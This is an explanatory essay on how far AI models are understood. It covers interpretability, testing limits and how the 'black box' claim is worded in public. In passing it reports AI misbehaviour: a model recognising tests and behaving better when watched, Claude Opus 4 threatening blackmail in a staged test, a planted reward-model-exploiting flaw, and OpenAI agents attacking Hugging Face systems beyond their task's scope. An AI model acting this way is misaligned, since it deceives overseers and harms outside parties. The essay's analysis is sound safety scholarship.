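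Rare failures are harder to measure than average success. Suppose a company tests 1,000 conversations, chosen at random from the kind its users have, and none contains a dangerous answer. The company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.3%. At a million conversations a day, that could still mean nearly 3,000 dangerous answers a day. To be equally confident that there are fewer than one a day, the company would have to test about three million conversations without finding any.

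This calculation also assumes that the test conversations resemble the real ones. The climate network in the earlier example failed when the ocean became warmer than anything in its training, and no number of tests at normal temperatures would have revealed that. People who try to get around a model's safety training also don't choose their prompts at random. Amodei points out that there are a huge number of possible tricks and that developers can discover them only in practice.

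Tests are weakest when the model can recognize them, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently did in the staged blackmail scenario. Amodei compares testing for deception to asking people whether they are terrorists. You can learn something from how they answer, but you wouldn't rely on it.

### Aspirin, ether and steam engines

Amodei calls the lack of understanding of AI "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Three technologies are obvious counterexamples:

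- **Anesthetics.** William Morton publicly demonstrated ether in Boston in 1846. Researchers have since identified many of the proteins that anesthetics act on, but they still have no agreed account of how the drugs switch off consciousness.
- **Aspirin.** Bayer began selling it in 1899. In 1971 John Vane showed that it blocks the body's production of prostaglandins, substances that contribute to pain and inflammation.
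- **Steam engines.** Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of a mine in 1712. Sadi Carnot published his theory of how much work an engine can get from heat in 1824, and physicists worked out the laws of thermodynamics around 1850.

People have often used and improved a technology for decades before they could explain it. In the 1770s John Smeaton made Newcomen's engine more efficient by running systematic experiments on a small test engine, much as AI developers now try out settings on small models.

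Someone defending Amodei could reply that in each of these cases people understood the thing they had made. Chemists knew the structure of aspirin but didn't understand the human body. Newcomen knew what every valve in his engine was for, although he lacked a general theory of heat. With a language model, the part nobody can explain is inside the product. Kunin similarly argues that bridge engineers decide on a bridge's parts directly, while the designers of a neural network choose only the conditions of training, and their choices "don't directly go into the final product".

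This reply is good, but it doesn't justify the word "unprecedented", because people have also grown other things they couldn't explain. Farmers bred wheat and dogs for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes. They chose the parents and the conditions, and the resulting mechanism was inside the plant or animal. Amodei's own comparison with a plant or a bacterial colony suggests the same precedent.

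A narrower claim holds up better. Language models are software, but they do an enormous range of tasks and nobody wrote the method for most of them. That combination has no close precedent. Ordinary software does things because someone programmed them in, as Amodei says of a video game character who speaks a line of dialogue. The narrower claim, though, is as much about how general the technology is as about ignorance of how it works.

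The old technologies also show the risks of using something without understanding it. Anesthesia became much safer in the twentieth century, largely through better monitoring, training and drugs, while its mechanism remained in dispute. But aspirin seemed safe for children for about 80 years before studies around 1980 linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children recovering from flu or chickenpox. Researchers found the link by comparing sick children with others, which required many cases but no knowledge of the mechanism.

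### The "fallacy of inscrutability"

Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher and co-author of *AI Snake Oil*, warned in a 2025 VentureBeat interview against the "fallacy of inscrutability", the idea that people can't responsibly use or regulate a system unless they fully understand its internals. He argues that society doesn't judge most technologies that way, and that they should be judged on how reliably they perform under real conditions.

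Kapoor considers interpretability valuable but "neither necessary nor sufficient" for safe behavior. Many of the most effective safety measures, such as a filter that checks a model's answers before users see them, don't require looking inside the model. He also distinguishes a model's capability from its power, which depends on what people connect the model to. If a model can draft a bank transfer but only a person can send it, a mistake in the draft moves no money unless that person approves it.

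He is right that responsible use doesn't require full understanding, as aspirin shows. But his standard is reliability under real conditions, and measuring that requires observing those conditions often enough. This is realistic for a customer service bot, but much harder for a system whose worst failure would happen once, in circumstances nobody has tried. A filter's designers also need to know which answers to block.

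### The comparison with Deep Blue

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the opposite view in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare language models with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. They say Deep Blue's engineers could have explained exactly what every number in the program meant and predicted with some confidence how changing it would affect the program. They say interpretability research has achieved less than a thousandth of that understanding for AI, though they note that they didn't calculate this figure.

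Their favorite example of progress involves a mistake chatbots used to make, which was to answer that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Researchers at the independent lab Transluce looked inside Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct and found strong activations that an automatic system had linked to the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. As a date or a Bible verse, 9.11 comes after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky applauded at the demonstration because he had never seen anyone debug a language model's reasoning so directly. He also noted that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program.

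Deep Blue's engineers couldn't predict its moves, even with complete knowledge of the program, because doing so in their heads would have required them to play chess as well as it did. But they did know its limits. Deep Blue searched for good chess moves, and nothing in the program could have led it to lie to its operators or look for a way around a rule. Nobody can read such limits off a language model's weights, and Amodei gives this as a reason why companies keep AI out of some critical applications. This is a better argument from Deep Blue than the one about the meaning of each number, since an engineer could know a program's limits without knowing every number in it.

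Like Kapoor, Yudkowsky and Soares deny that interpretability is sufficient. They argue that seeing what an AI is thinking doesn't automatically let people change it. Kapoor wants people to treat AI as a "normal technology" like electricity, which took decades to change the world and which people made safer as they used it. Yudkowsky and Soares, however, are worried about an AI smart enough to come up with strategies its creators never considered. Its record in earlier tests would be poor evidence of what it would do next, and a single failure might leave no chance to learn from it. Kapoor's argument doesn't address that case, though Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't show that today's chatbots are like that.

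### Interpretability in safety audits

Looking inside a model should be useful in safety audits if it can catch what tests miss. Amodei describes an experiment in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and other teams tried to find it. The flaw was a hidden habit of exploiting errors in reward models, the same kind that Lindsey and colleagues later traced. Three of the four teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. The fourth could only send the model prompts, while the others could also examine its internals and search its training data. The experiment therefore shows that access helps, but not how much interpretability contributed. It also used a model built for the exercise, with a flaw that the organizers knew was there.

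Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Its system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, was the company's first to include tests based on interpretability. The model had sometimes written that it suspected it was in a test, so the auditors investigated whether this suspicion explained its good behavior. They looked for internal patterns whose response to safety tests had grown stronger during training, and found some related to fake or suspicious content. When they suppressed patterns of this kind, the model misbehaved more often in some tests.

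The audit gave a reason to discount part of a good test result, which ordinary testing could not easily have done. It found no hidden goal but could not rule one out. The auditors knew what to look for because the model had mentioned its suspicion in plain words. Outsiders could not repeat the work because Anthropic keeps the weights private.

In 2025 Amodei set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. One audit that explains part of one test result falls far short of that goal.

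### From ignorance to risk

People can predict some of a model's behavior without knowing the mechanism behind it. For example, a hospital that uses a model to draft letters can measure how often doctors have to correct them, and expect a similar rate next month if the kinds of letters and the model stay the same. Whether to trust the model with this job depends mainly on that rate and on the doctors reading the drafts.

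The argument is much stronger if its conclusion is that nobody can rule out a particular kind of behavior. Someone who understood a model's method well enough could show that it has no way of recognizing a test, just as Deep Blue had no way of lying. Without that knowledge, people can rely only on the cases they have tried, which don't cover rare failures, unfamiliar situations or a model that behaves differently when it detects a test. This matters little when mistakes are minor and easy to notice, but a lot when a model can act by itself and one mistake would do great harm.

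An unknown mechanism could be harmless, so not knowing how a model works doesn't show that it is dangerous. Amodei concedes that opacity makes it hard to find solid evidence of dangerous tendencies as well as hard to rule them out. Anyone who argues that a model is dangerous needs other evidence, such as experiments in which training produces deception. A clean test record supports the claim that a model is safe only if there is evidence that it would have behaved the same way had it not recognized the tests.

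## How the claim is worded in public

Most people encounter the claim as a single sentence in a news column, a speech or a slide. That leaves little room to distinguish between the arithmetic a model performs, how it was trained, the method it learned and why it gave a particular answer, so whether the claim is true can depend on a word like "exactly" or "fully".

### Two columns in Axios

In June 2025, VandeHei and Allen wrote in Axios that companies building large language models "don't know exactly why or how they work", and called this indisputable. They were right about the methods the models learn and how they reach particular answers, but wrong about the arithmetic the models perform and how they are trained. Later in the column, they wrote that engineers know what they set in motion and which data sources the models draw on.

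The claim also lost the qualifier "exactly". By the end, it was that the models make things up and threaten people, "and no one knows why". Three months earlier, Lindsey and colleagues had published part of the reason Claude invents facts, so "no one fully knows why" would have been accurate. The claim was not indisputable either, since Arlie Coles had disputed it in print in 2023.

In their September 2026 column, they write more cautiously that the makers of AI can't fully control it "because they don't fully understand it". The word "fully" makes the claim about understanding almost impossible to refute, but the "because" is debatable. Nora Belrose thinks developers can control a model well through training without fully explaining how it works inside, and Yudkowsky and Soares think that even a good explanation wouldn't give people control.

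In the same column, VandeHei and Allen quoted OpenAI's Sam Altman, who had written that "no one fully understands the consequences of this". That is different from claiming that nobody knows how the systems work. In 1900, engineers knew how car engines worked, but nobody fully understood what cars would do to cities.

Their main example was an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents working on a coding test attacked the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. Investigators found something like a reason. One agent had written that the attack was outside the intended scope, but that the task was impossible and other agents were doing it too. This isn't the whole explanation, because written reasoning can misrepresent what a model computes. But the investigators also struggled with the amount of evidence, which was so large that they left much of the analysis to AI agents they considered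 unreliable.

### Experts and the people who quote them

Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher known for his work on sparse autoencoders, said in 2024 that it was "quite accurate" to say we don't understand how neural networks work. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, a blog about AI, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind "strongly seconded" this. Nanda had published his explanation of the addition network a year earlier, so he obviously didn't mean every neural network. Other researchers would have understood that both men meant large ones, but a newspaper reader might not have.

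The claim also changes when other people retell it. Amodei said that we don't understand how our own AI creations work. Windows Central's *Anthropic's CEO says "we do not understand how our own AI creations work"* turned this into an admission that the company lacks "a precise working knowledge" of its AI. But Anthropic does have working knowledge of its models. It can train and adapt them, run them for millions of people and estimate their loss in advance.

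A short qualification can fix the problem. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast, wrote that we don't know how AIs think or why they do what they do, and then added, "Or at least, we don't know much."

### Official versions

A panel led by Yoshua Bengio writes the International AI Safety Report for governments. In the interim edition of May 2024, it wrote that developers still understood little about how their general-purpose models operate. The word "little" has held up better than "nothing" would have, but "operate" could also refer to the models' arithmetic, which developers know completely.

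The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 words the claim more carefully, describing the inner workings of the most advanced AI systems as poorly understood. According to the plan, technologists know at a high level how language models work but often can't explain why a model produced a specific output, which makes behavior hard to predict. The word "often" leaves room for the cases that researchers have traced. The plan also proposes a research program on interpretability.

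The phrase "at a high level" is the weak part of this claim. Engineers mostly don't know the algorithm, which is the middle of Marr's three levels, but they do know the levels above and below it. Yudkowsky and Soares show why the level matters with a car's differential, the gears that let two wheels on the same axle turn at different speeds. In their supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they write that someone who asks how a differential works would rightly roll their eyes at an answer about quantum fields, because the answer would be correct but the person wanted to know about the gears.

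### "AIs are black boxes"

The answer slide in Barak Shoshany's university quiz read, "AIs are black boxes; no one fully understands how they actually work!" As Henry observes, this combines the claim that people can't look inside AIs with the claim that they haven't finished making sense of what is there. People who have the weights can look inside, but even they haven't finished making sense of what they see.

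Shoshany worded the claim better on another slide, where he wrote that "we have very limited understanding of what the network actually learns". This sentence specifies what people don't understand, and it would be false if researchers worked out most of it. The quiz answer would still be true in that case, because "fully" sets such a high standard.

### The claim that the problem was solved

In November 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, sent President Biden a letter defending open-source AI. Its signers included Yann LeCun, then the head of AI research at Meta, the programmer John Carmack and the economist Tyler Cowen. The letter said that although advocates of safety rules often mention the "black box" nature of AI models, recent advancements in the AI sector "have resolved this issue".

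On December 6, Martin Casado, a general partner at the firm, made the same claim to a US Senate forum in slightly different words. *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (Casado, 2023) says that recent advances "have now solved this problem". Andreessen Horowitz's *written evidence on Large Language Models* for a House of Lords inquiry uses the "resolved" version. The firm seems to have reused its American text without much editing, because the British evidence also says that "America's AI leadership is crucial".

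None of the quoted sentences mentions a specific advance. The best-known result of that autumn was Bricken and colleagues' sparse autoencoder for a one-layer transformer. Anthropic did not report the same kind of result for a commercial model until the following May.

The sentence mattered because Casado's argument about security depended on it. He wrote that open-source software is safe because thousands or even millions of people examine each line and find the flaws. This works for ordinary programs, whose lines are instructions that a programmer can read. But a language model's code is short, and nearly everything that distinguishes a good model from a dangerous one is in the weights. Volunteers can download the weights but can't find a bad instruction by reading them. This is the black-box objection, and the claim that someone had solved the problem appeared to answer it.

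A weaker claim would have been true. Outsiders can examine and test a model when a company publishes its weights, but they can't do that with a closed model.

Nanda replied that almost any machine learning researcher should have known the statement was false, and that it was "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". In June 2024 Carmack said he hadn't proofread the letter. He called the statement "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue". Casado also acknowledged, when pressed, that it wasn't true. Yudkowsky and Soares write that, as far as they know, neither the firm nor any signatory has contacted either government to correct it.

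Interpretability researchers argued about whether Anthropic's enthusiastic publicity had encouraged the mistake. Some said Anthropic had been clear about how much work remained, so the firm that made the mistake had only itself to blame.

### "Grown, not made"

Wattenberg's tomato plant and Olah's trellis comparisons are popularly shortened to the idea that AI is "grown, not made". The interviewer on the 80,000 Hours podcast used this idea when speaking with Nanda, and Alex Mallen, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, told Axios that "you're sort of growing it".

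Trott has himself compared AI systems to things that are grown, though he has mixed feelings about the comparison. He likes the verb "grow" because it can describe what a plant does and what a farmer does, so it allows for the role people play. Dark matter is also poorly understood, but it would be a worse comparison because nobody produced it.

Trott writes that the metaphor doesn't convey what people fail to understand, or why. He offers a stranger comparison that does, in which engineers train a machine of cogs and levers to give off certain patterns of exhaust fumes. It learns to do this very well, and to everyone's surprise it also starts to drive, steering sensibly in response to its surroundings. The engineers don't know why it learned to drive, or which cogs make it turn left. Trott decided to describe the situation literally in future instead of relying on the metaphor.

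That seems the right decision, because the metaphor misleads in two other ways. A tomato plant's genes, not the gardener, largely determine what kind of plant it becomes, while developers choose the objective they train a model on and aim for particular results. Companies deliberately train their chatbots to refuse certain requests, so a person who complains that someone "programmed" ChatGPT to refuse is wrong about the method but right about who is responsible. "Not made" is also false, since people made ChatGPT. "Trained, not programmed" is just as short and avoids these problems.

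### Does the mystery help the companies?

Salvaggio thinks that talk of black boxes serves the AI industry by making its products seem more mysterious than they are, which helps sell them, and by turning attention from people whom AI harms now to imagined future systems. He was responding partly to the June 2025 Axios column and its account of a test in which Claude Opus 4 threatened to blackmail an engineer.

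He concedes that Amodei's sentence is accurate in context, because nobody understands how the network's connected neurons work together, but he objects to using it to answer other questions. He defines transparency as publishing the training data, the criteria for choosing it, the system prompt (the standing instructions that a company adds to every conversation) and any changes the company makes to a user's text. People chose all of these and could disclose them tomorrow. Interpretability is research into what the network does with them.

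Salvaggio's clearest example is Elon Musk's chatbot Grok. Musk had promised an AI that would seek the maximum truth, and Salvaggio writes that a line in Grok's hidden system prompt set it apart at its launch. The line told it to give "truthful and based insights" and to challenge mainstream narratives if necessary. Anyone who saw that line could understand it, but how the model turned it into a particular opinion about a particular politician is a question for interpretability.

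People outside the companies also confuse understanding a model's internals with controlling it. In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, published on openparliament.ca, the campaigner Andrea Miotti discussed Grok and the abusive images it had produced. He said that not even the creators of such systems "fully know how to understand" them internally or how to control them. He allowed that the immediate remedies for the images might differ, but called the underlying problem the same. Yet a company can refuse a whole category of image requests, or switch off the feature, without understanding the model's internals.

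Salvaggio goes too far in the other direction when he explains the blackmail. He writes that the prompt left the model only two options, blackmail or shutdown, and that the model followed statistical patterns in language, so "we know how that part works". But Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not threaten blackmail in a similar scenario until researchers suppressed the internal patterns that represent being in a test. Nobody could have predicted this difference just from knowing that both models continue text plausibly. He also writes that what appears most often in the data appears most often in the output, but that can't explain how the addition network correctly answered sums it had never seen.

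His point about motives is fair, but those motives don't all favor the same claim. As he says, without the awe, a technology that its makers can't control is just "a shoddy system". Andreessen Horowitz also had money in AI, and when the subject was regulation, it told two governments that how AI works was no longer a mystery. Commercial interest is a good reason to check either claim, but it doesn't show which one is true.

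### What the percentages are percentages of

In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, Lord Goldsmith quoted Amodei as saying that maybe we understand 3% of how AI systems work, which was very different from the evidence the Lords' committee had received (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026). Goldsmith used the figure to argue that "we do not even understand where things are today". It was at least a year old, since The Algorithmic Bridge had quoted it in 2024, before Anthropic published its circuit tracing research.

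Several such numbers are in circulation, and they differ by a factor of thousands.

| Figure | Who gave it | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | Amodei | "How" neural networks work, with no unit |
| Less than 0.01% | Jacob Hilton | The best models, as a whole |
| Less than 0.1% | Yudkowsky and Soares | The understanding that Deep Blue's engineers had of their program |
| 0.02% to 2% | Yudkowsky and Soares | The progress interpretability would need to tackle the big problems in AI |
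| About 90% | Cammarata | Neuron poles with one main job in one open model |

The last figure comes from an audit of labels for single neurons. It is consistent with the others because the same knowledge can give a high or low percentage, depending on what is counted. Arora and colleagues' grammar circuit had 1,000 neurons and about 100,000 connections. A researcher who had good labels for 900 of the neurons but hadn't worked out any of the connections would have explained 90% of the neurons, but less than 1% of the neurons and connections combined. If she cared only about which verb the model picks, she might reasonably say she had explained hardly anything.

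Yudkowsky and Soares say they didn't calculate their one-thousandth. They also estimate that the field is between 1/50 and 1/5,000 as far along as it needs to be, which is a hundredfold range. That is an estimate of something different, because if the goal were only to detect lies, the field could be near it while most of the model remained unexplained. Amodei's "maybe" suggests that he didn't mean his number to be precise either. They all say that the amount understood is small, and the exact figures add little to that.

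Comparisons with the brain have the same problem. In March 2025 Josh Batson, an Anthropic researcher, told Fortune (2025) that "in another year or two" we would know more about how these models think than about how people do, because researchers can run every experiment they want on a model. Yudkowsky and Soares say neuroscientists know more about the brains of AI researchers than AI researchers know about their AIs. Nobody can say who is closer to being right without a measure of understanding that applies to both brains and AI models.

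### A test of understanding

Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, proposes something that could serve as a measure of understanding, at least for neural networks. The proposal starts from failures that are too rare for testing to find. For example, a model might behave normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Someone who really understood the model should be able to work out from its internals how often it will fail.

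He turns this idea into a formal definition, which he calls the "matching sampling principle". Roughly, an explanation of a network is good enough if it lets you use the network's internals to estimate its average behavior at least as accurately as running it on random inputs would, with the same amount of computing.

The nine-parameter network can pass such a test. Suppose its two inputs are random whole numbers from 0 to 9, and we want its average output. We could run it on 100 random pairs and take the average, which would typically be off by about 0.4. But we know that the network outputs 2 minus the sum of its inputs whenever that sum is at least 1. The average sum is 9, so the average output should be 2 − 9 = −7. The only exception is the pair (0, 0), for which the network outputs 0 instead of 2. That pair comes up once in 100 times and lowers the average by 0.02, so the exact answer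 is −7.02, which we found without running the network.

Hilton's team has tried to estimate how likely rare outputs are in transformers with one to four layers. Searching for inputs that trigger the rare output worked better than extrapolating from the model's scores on ordinary inputs, and both beat plain random testing.

Another measure of understanding is the length of a proof. You can prove that the addition network gets at least a certain share of its sums right by running it on all 12,769 pairs. That proof is valid, but it's long and requires no understanding of the network. A much shorter proof has to use some fact about how the network works, such as the waves. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues tried this on small transformers that pick the largest number from a list. They wrote 102 kinds of proof and found that the shorter ones seemed to require more understanding, and that a more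 faithful account of the mechanism gave a stronger guarantee.

So understanding can be measured, for example by the accuracy that a proof of a given length can guarantee. But these networks are very small, and neither approach can yet replace the 3% with a measured figure for a chatbot.

### What listeners already believe

*Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the public thinks programmers wrote every ability ChatGPT has, and feels safe because it assumes someone understands how the system works. The post recommends correcting this with the message "Powerful AIs Are Black Boxes", because campaigners can get only about five words across. Its author expects greater public concern to help the case for regulation. The author also acknowledges having no hard data on what the public believes.

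In the Searchlight Institute survey, 45% of respondents thought that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database. This isn't quite what the post predicted, but it also implies that people understand chatbots, since people build databases and know how they work. One commenter had heard the database explanation even from friends with programming experience.

Other commenters thought the post exaggerated. One pointed out that, by the post's standard, nobody understands the weather or the gases in a rocket's exhaust, yet people fly in planes and launch rockets. Another accepted that AI might be about as unpredictable as the weather, but called it "quite a stretch" to say that nobody has any idea how it works. The body of the post supports them, since it says that researchers understand the architecture and much about training, and that only the specific algorithms are unknown. The author replied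 that comparing AI to the weather would hardly reassure someone who had thought of AI as ordinary software.

One commenter proposed "AIs are trained, not designed" as an alternative with the same number of words. For the 45%, this is more useful than "black box", which someone who pictures a database may take to mean that the company keeps the database locked. The word "trained" at least contradicts that picture. People do design the architecture, though.

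These are guesses about how people interpret a slogan, and an experiment could check them. Researchers could show different wordings to randomly chosen groups, then ask whether engineers can list the training data, read the weights, or stop a chatbot from answering a certain kind of question. If people who had read "nobody knows how AI works" said no more often than the others, that wording would be misinforming them about what engineers can do.

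Until someone runs it, the safest course is to name the part that people don't understand.

| Wording | What it gets right | A more exact version |
|---|---|---|
| "Nobody knows how AI works" | Nobody can describe everything a large model has learned to do | Engineers know a language model's arithmetic and how they trained it, but nobody can fully describe the methods it learned |
| Companies "don't know exactly why or how they work" | The makers don't have the answer either | Companies know how they built their models but usually can't explain in detail why a model gave a particular answer |
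| "AIs are black boxes" | Seeing the numbers isn't the same as understanding them | Anyone with the weights can see every number in a model, but researchers can explain only some of what the numbers do |
| They can't control AI "because they don't fully understand it" | Ignorance of the mechanism makes some dangers hard to rule out | Without knowing a model's methods, developers can't be sure how it will behave in situations they haven't tested |
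| Advances "have resolved" the black-box problem | Researchers can look inside and explain some of what they find | Researchers have traced some steps behind some answers, and most remain unexplained |
| "Grown, not made" | Nobody wrote the model's methods | People choose the design, the data and the objective, and training sets the parameters |
| "We understand 3%" | The amount is small but more than zero | Researchers have explained a few mechanisms in large models, and there is no agreed way to measure how much is left |
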